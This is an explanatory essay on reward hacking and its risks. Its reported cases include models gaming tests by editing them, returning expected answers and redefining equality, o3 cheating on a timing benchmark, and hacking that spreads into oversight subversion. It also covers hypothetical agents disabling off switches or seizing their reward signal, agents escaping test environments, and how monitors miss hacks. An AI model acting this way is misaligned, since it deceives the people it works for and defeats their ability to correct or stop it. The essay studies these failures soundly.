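A system rewarded for producing a correct proof can earn that reward without making the proof clear. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof runs to 166 pages, and the mathematicians who spoke to NPR thought it was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

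Mathematicians wanted more than a yes-or-no answer. Buckmaster hoped that a solution would provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. An objective based only on whether a proof is valid does not include those benefits. NPR put the cost of the computation at $6 million to $10 million.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is even harder to follow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper. Several independent checkers verified every step. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

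People can make AI proofs easier to understand. Alon and colleagues turned the unit distance proof into a short argument that other mathematicians can adapt, and one of the colleagues, Thomas Bloom, thought the proof taught a moderate amount about geometry. Experts have also made sense of an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one who called its implications "staggering". Explaining such proofs takes skilled work, as did extracting AlphaZero's ideas about chess, and the original objective does not reward that work.

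In mathematics, people can rely on a result without following the proof if they understand the statement that the computer has checked. They still need to read that statement carefully. OpenAI's theorem, for example, concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official prize problem allows such a force, but someone interested in a fluid without one would need a different theorem. Outside mathematics there is often no equivalent of Lean. If a system proposes a treatment that no doctor understands, the hospital can judge it only by how the system's earlier proposals turned out, and for a rare disease there may be no earlier proposals.

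## Why can maximising a slightly wrong objective give a much worse result?

When AlphaGo played a move that no expert expected, its developers had no reason to worry, because it shared their objective of winning. Most goals are harder to measure. Developers have a true objective, such as software that works, and give the system a proxy objective, such as passing a set of tests. A system that is free to discover new methods can then find one that scores well on the proxy but fails the true objective, which is called reward hacking.

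### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, which involved a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, their reinforcement learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

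DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which guides an agent towards a distant goal by rewarding it along the way. Such a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose that finishing earns 1,000 points, the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each, and a lap of the lagoon hits three of them. Finishing the race then earns at most 1,200 points, while 50 laps of the lagoon earn 1,500. The designers could avoid this by giving the agent points for getting closer to the finish and deducting the same number for moving away, so a full circle would earn nothing.

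### Coding agents and their tests

The boat's controller had no information about races, so it could not detect that circling was not the point. Language models can often detect when they are missing the point of a task. In a test described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code had already calculated the right answer for comparison. o3's program found and returned that answer, and it disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

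METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's attempts at one collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in another collection, where the model could see the whole scoring function. These evaluations gave o3 no reward for a high score, so METR thinks the model learned the behaviour in training.

Finding such cases usually means reading through a model's work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. In a "one-off" task, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. In a "conflicting" task, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

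On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting versions, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off tasks adapted from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems. The models used four methods:

- editing the tests, despite an instruction not to
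- recognising a test's input and returning the answer it demanded
- counting how often a test called the program, and giving a different answer each time
- redefining "equals" so that any comparison came out true

More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The figures date from 2025, and developers have since replaced these models. The tasks could not be completed honestly, so the figures probably overstate how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks.

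### Effects on a model's wider behaviour

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack rewards in their training tasks could also become misaligned much more broadly. As *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) summarises the finding, these models reason about undesirable goals, cooperate with malicious people and try to subvert oversight.

Developers prevented most of this harm by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to hack, but its misbehaviour does not spread beyond hacking. A natural explanation is that a model with permission to hack does not learn to break rules in general.

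*Shallow Beliefs* tested a related method, which first trained models on artificial documents to make them regard reward hacking as acceptable. The models described it positively, even when researchers pressed them to say otherwise. But after learning to hack, they were more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated approval of hacking is therefore not enough to stop the wider effects, and it remains unclear why the prompt works.

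### Selection favours errors

Failures like these are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several mechanisms can produce them. The simplest requires only that the proxy contain random errors.

Suppose a system chooses among 100 options. Each has a true value and an error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is the sum of the two. On average, the highest-scoring option scores about 3.5 but has a true value of about 1.8, because the winner is usually both good and overrated.

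Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If true values and errors are normal and average 0, an option with proxy score *x* has an expected true value of

*x* × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

When the errors and the true values have equal variances, the winner's true value is on average half its score. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, it is only a fifth. The designers will be disappointed in either case, but searching more options still helps. With 10,000 options and equal variances, the winner's true value rises to about 2.7.

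This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, such as one where an error exceeds any size *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*. Among 100 options, the largest error is typically more than 100, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3. The option with the largest error is almost always chosen, whatever its true value. The chosen option's true value averages about 0.02, and adding more options brings this average even closer to 0. A bug in a scoring program can act like one of these very large errors. In another of METR's examples, o3 redefined "equals" so that the scorer accepted any answer as correct.

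Independent errors can make a search useless, but they cannot make its expected result worse than a random choice. The expected result can be worse than random only if whatever raises the proxy score also damages something people value.

### Features left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how maximising an incomplete objective can give a much worse result. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all being high at once. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these features, and the machine maximises that objective as far as it can.

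If the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, and score higher. The resources an omitted feature uses are enough reason to reduce it, even if the objective doesn't directly reward the reduction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of these four quantities cannot exceed 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each:

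| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because revenue and engagement started so low. Designers who checked the system midway would conclude the proxy was working well. By the end, users and designers are worse off than if the system had done nothing.

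The loss is limited here, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, true utility eventually drops below any given level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or harmful. One common reason is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of revenue adds less utility or takes more from everything else. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising for as long as it can, whereas many real systems stop sooner.

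An objective that includes every feature can still give a much worse result if the weights are wrong. Suppose the recommender's objective contains all four features but gives revenue 100 times the weight of the others. Maximising it puts revenue at almost 10 and the rest at 0.1 each, for a true utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the result of leaving two features out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to machines whose objectives include all the features people care about, and finds conditions under which maximising those objectives can still be catastrophic. This proves that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

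### Measuring overoptimisation

A proxy can also be accurate at first and become misleading as the system moves away from familiar cases. For example, longer answers may usually be better in a language model's training data, so a reward model learns to score length highly. When the language model is strongly optimised for that score, it produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

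Gao and colleagues measured how this happens. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of these. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Picking the best of 1,000 answers, for instance, gives a divergence of about 5.9. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores follow these curves:

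- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The starting policy scores 0. The number α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to 0 when *d* is 5, and beyond that the optimised policy is worse than the starting one.

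The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the decline to answers moving outside the proxy's training data, because normally distributed errors alone would never make the gold score fall. But the gold model was itself a stand-in, so the experiment left out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

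The problem remains in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true objective. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the overall shape is better established than the exact formula.

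The most recent measurements concern how much a proxy's designers need to know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. According to their theory, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

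√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation cannot help without more comparisons. These are expensive to rely on, because logarithms grow so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. This test hardly distinguishes √ln M from ln M, but √ln M fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when the researchers made about a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking. However, they selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and have yet to test the formula with human judges or by training a policy.

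### What counts as reward hacking?

Researchers disagree about how to define reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as a possible conflict between two reward functions. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

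J(π) < J(π′) and J̃(π) > J̃(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less, so the proxy and the true objective are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms has a higher score but a lower true value than another set, so the pair is unhackable.

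That changes if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, its proxy score and true value are both 0.6. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its proxy score falls to 0.5 but its true value rises to 1.5, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in any MDP that allows all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same value.

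The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition of an unhackable proxy is very strict. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, whose proxy counts as hackable if a policy that solves climate change would score badly on dishwashing, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking.

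*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the proxy as hackable under this definition if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, choosing an overrated option from 100 is not reward hacking, because the result is still better than a random choice. Gao and colleagues' language models hack their reward only when their gold score falls below 0, well after its peak. If the recommender's starting state represents its base policy, the recommender does hack its reward, because true utility falls from 16 to 14.1.

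### Are these failures mild and easy to patch?

One response is that reward hacking is a nuisance that engineers can fix as it appears. There is some evidence for this. The boat harmed nobody, and METR calls the cheating it observed relatively benign, because the programs usually fail in obvious ways and the models openly describe what they are doing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases are benign and that designers can typically correct the objective.

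Some corrections greatly reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

But a correction that works for one model or method may not work for another. Under the strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time, and the option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stops a model from editing them, but not from recognising a test and returning the answer needed to pass it. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. Even when METR said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated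 in 14 of 20 attempts. Zhong and colleagues' instructions may have worked better because they gave the models something else to do when the tests were wrong.

Penalising hacks in training is riskier, because developers can penalise only the ones they detect. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench ones. In one case, a monitor let cheating through because the model had described it as "backward compatibility". Suppose a monitor catches 65% of hacks, a detected hack gets a reward of 0, and an undetected hack or an honest success gets 1. Hacking then gets an average reward of 0.35, which is more than honest work gets on any task where it succeeds less than 35% of the time. Training also reinforces the kinds of hack the monitor misses. METR therefore suggests using detected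 hacks to repair the scoring function instead of penalising the model for them.

Designers also need to know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues did predict the decline in their experiments, but they had a gold model to measure it. Developers who have only the proxy see its score keep rising. Maier and colleagues also argue that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation pressure. That claim is harder to support, because being unable to rule out a failure does not make it likely.

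Patching is therefore easiest to justify when failures are visible, do little harm and can be reversed, as in the boat race. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can keep improving the result by updating an incomplete objective if they know which features matter most at each stage, the machine does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for them to respond. They must also remain able to make the update, which a machine pursuing the old objective might have reason to prevent.

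## Would a capable enough maximiser of a fixed objective be catastrophic?

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 1 if its parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. The robot has a 2% chance of breaking down and a separate 10% chance of being switched off by its owner before it delivers. Its expected utility is then 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. If it can disable the off switch without delaying the delivery, its expected utility rises to 0.98, so under the MEU principle it should disable the switch. It has this incentive because the parcel will not arrive if the robot is off. The robot needs no wish to survive, and its utility function doesn't mention the switch.

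The designers could subtract 0.2 for disabling the switch. The robot would then leave the switch alone, because disabling it would score only 0.78, compared with 0.88 for leaving it. But the designers would have to anticipate this and every other way the robot could stop its owner from using the switch, such as locking a door.

### Goals that serve other goals

Disabling the switch is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These are tendencies to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

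The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought that "drive" wrongly suggested a psychological urge. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but filing one avoids trouble that would interfere with their other aims. His own argument combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones:

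- staying in existence, in order to keep working towards the goal
- keeping the goal unchanged, because a future self with a different goal would not work towards the present one
- reasoning better and knowing more
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire resources. Bostrom considers a maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it may be 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, and each further check would make it slightly surer. If checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

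Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Knowledge and technology may take more resources to acquire than they are worth to it, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may gain little by trying to expand. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that an agent's utility function may be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, which would give the agent little reason to seek control. As the paperclip example shows, an easily satisfied utility function has this effect only if the agent is also content to be fairly sure that it has succeeded.

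Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For an expected-utility maximiser, the obvious account is that an action promotes the goal if it raises expected utility. It is less clear what promoting a goal would mean for an agent without a utility function, so Bostrom's argument is strongest for machines that maximise expected utility.

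### Counting reward functions

Bostrom supported his thesis with examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a related result about Markov decision processes. A small example shows the main idea. A machine can either shut down and stay off for ever, or stay on and go to one of three outcomes, A, B or C, where it remains. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward at its final destination matters.

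The rewards 10, 6, 4 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes, one to each, in 24 ways. The machine should shut down in the six where being off gets the 10, and stay on in the other 18, where A, B or C gets it.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. Take any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for A. A now has the highest reward, so the machine should stay on. Each reward function that favours shutdown has its own swapped partner that favours staying on, so those favouring shutdown cannot be the majority. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. The same reasoning applies, with some further conditions, whenever the possibilities that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another.

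Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by finding the best average reward an agent could get from its position under each of many reward functions, then averaging the results. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a machine that is off has a power of 1/2, because it has to accept whatever reward comes with being off. A machine that can still choose the best of three outcomes has a power of 3/4.

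The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left leads straight to a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem assumes a finite MDP whose state the agent can observe, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. An agent with a low discount factor might shut down to avoid a single unpleasant step on the way to A.

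The theorem also does not imply that the machine would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The philosopher David Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a machine might equally avoid shutdown to benefit humanity or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown makes a harmful machine harder to stop, but it is not a reason to expect the machine to be harmful.

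Counting rearrangements also treats them all alike, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. If they give the highest reward to being off, the 18 arrangements that favour staying on don't affect what the machine does. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it might still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the count more directly. Suppose the designers replace the single off state with six harmless ones, in which the machine counts sheep in slightly different ways and from which it can never return. Six of the nine outcomes are now in Dreamland, so two-thirds of the possible arrangements of nine different rewards put the highest reward there. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make a machine safe by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible machine would instead value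 all six states about equally and treat them as one, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, in the original example as well as this one.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It does not affect the delivery robot example, because the robot's reason for disabling the switch comes from its own utility function, not from a count of other possible utility functions.

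Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to many agents that are not optimal, provided that changing a parameter such as the utility function can redirect their choices. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár extended it in 2023 to goals learned in training. They argued that a machine that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

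Turner now has serious reservations about the theorems. *The Veto Variable* cites his argument that trained policies do not optimise reward, so a result about optimal policies may not apply to trained ones. He considers his earlier focus on optimal policies a mistake, and he rejects arguments that predict the result of training by counting the possible results. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function.

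### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues avoid counting reward functions. They calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their model has four parts:

- An outcome is everything that happens as a result of running the agent. For a coding agent, it might be the whole future record of requests, data and test results.
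- An environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The agent knows the environment, but the designer has to specify the objective without that knowledge.
- The true reward *r*\* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences.
- The proxy reward *r̂* is the objective the agent receives. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

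Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The model does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that such a policy can achieve.

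Alternatively, an agent may know the environment perfectly but maximise a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. It might rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary formula. The best expected true reward in this case is the primordial value, V̄, and the standard deviation of the true reward is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues expect both to be close to 0 and V₀ to be well above them. They call any performance below a safety threshold V† catastrophic, and choose V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, so that an uninformed policy can reach it. How much people would suffer from such a catastrophe depends on what the agent controls.

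If the agent's expected true reward is to reach V†, then under the theorem's assumptions

I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(Bern(V†), Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, the number of bits about the true reward that the proxy contains. Bern(*x*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, and the KL divergence measures how different the two coins are. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. *p* is the greatest expected attainability of any outcome, where the expectation is over the environments the agent might face.

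Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

If *p* is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a simple case, in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe and the correction for the standard deviation is unnecessary. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer does not know which group it will be, so the proxy has to give a good result in all of them. Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group,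 and information about one group does not help with another.

A file of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, but a person choosing between two answers provides at most one bit. A designer who relied on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, and the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used in their experiments on reward models had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much greater. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

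### Why the harm comes from competence

In the simple case, suppose an uninformed policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time, even though only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe. This is possible because uninformed actions rarely change much. An agent that knows nothing about its environment then has an expected true reward of 0.9. If the agent learns how to reach any attainable outcome but its proxy contains almost no information about the true reward, its expected true reward falls to about 0.01. The proxy was just as bad before, but the agent did not know how to act on it effectively.

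Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, people would be unlikely to accept any of its changes. But a highly capable agent could do serious harm if its reward depended on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. In the example, the agent reduces outages by loosening the limits, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

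The designers could forbid both changes once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's optimisation is weak enough.

Russell reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He argues that catastrophe is assured if a machine is highly competent and people cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine need not become conscious or invent its own objective. Russell's argument needs a further step, though, because some imperfect objectives do little harm however hard a machine pursues them. The information bound is meant to show when an imperfect objective is unlikely to be this harmless.

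### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout at 3:00 is bad would provide no information about whether one at 3:01 is bad. This assumption is unrealistic, and it accounts for much of the bound's size, because the designer needs separate information about each group of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells so that outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, but *p* is now the greatest expected attainability of any cell. If a capable agent could reach some cell 90% of the time, the bound in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits.

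They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much here, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, in a deterministic environment, either every outcome in a cell of similar outcomes is attainable or none is, so the cell is no more attainable than its members. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary goals. An agent could often bring about a year without a blackout, even though it could almost never bring about one exact record of that year's electricity use.

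However, "a year without a blackout" is not a cell in the theorem's sense, because it includes years in which the agent kept the lights on by bankrupting the company or cutting off a hospital's gas. A cell can be broad only if nothing people care about varies within it. The strength of the result therefore depends on how finely human preferences divide the possible futures, which the theorem does not specify. Even a small bound would not prove that a safe objective is easy to specify, since the bound is only a minimum.

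The bound also applies to information from any source. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and why, and this may supply far more information than a set of comparisons could. But the information has to shape the objective the agent maximises, and a model can know what people want without pursuing it. For example, OpenAI's o3 told METR that its plan to cheat did not follow the user's intention.

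Another assumption is that the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, people can watch what an agent does and correct it, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues consider this continual learning of preferences a promising way to reduce the risk, but it works only while people can still make corrections.

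The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Developers usually stop training long before a model finds such a policy, and then freeze its parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. They claim that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, but this claim does not extend to every system trained on those objectives.

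### Securing the reward itself

A better description of the designer's preferences might not be enough if the agent's objective is to maximise the signal it receives. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued this with an example in which the description is perfect. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

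The agent's reward could be either the number on the box or the number that the camera sees, since both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world.

It then has reason to make sure that nobody removes the paper. If the chance of keeping the reward is 99%, better defences might raise it to 99.9%, and further defences could always raise it a little more, as with the repeated checks on the 32 paperclips. These defences use energy and materials that people need. People who might take back control of the camera also threaten the reward.

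The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong built-in bias towards the interpretation its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent can test its hypotheses without giving up much reward, that it can take control of the reward, and that it can overcome people who try to stop it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered each assumption plausible for a sufficiently advanced agent, though someone could reasonably reject any of them. The assumption about bias is perhaps the most questionable, because designers have some influence over what an agent learns to care about. The argument also requires the agent to plan for future reward, which is a stronger condition than having been trained with rewards.

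In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen and four co-authors, including Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applied this reasoning to regulation. They argued that safety tests are unreliable for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. If such an agent recognises that it is being tested, it has reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that it cannot recognise may be dangerous to run. They proposed that governments prohibit developers from building such agents.

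### Would a machine go that far?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks the arguments for catastrophe need to show much more. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence that power is useful for many goals does not establish that agents would go that far.

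Thorstad applies the same standard to evidence of faulty objectives. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But this was a very simple system. A slight error in a machine's goals, such as valuing green tea a little too much, would also not lead it to disempower anyone. He argues that more capable systems, trained on a wide range of human writing, are less likely to misunderstand their instructions so badly.

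As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to test treatments, as Russell had described such a machine doing. The model answered that it would not, because its aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if developers trained it hard on a measure of cancer cures.

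In 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Levine notes that in a July incident at the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of agents set out to hack the site after adopting that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. These events show that agents can cross boundaries that people meant to enforce and can act together on a goal that no person gave them, but not that the agents were maximising a fixed objective or wanted power for any lasting purpose.

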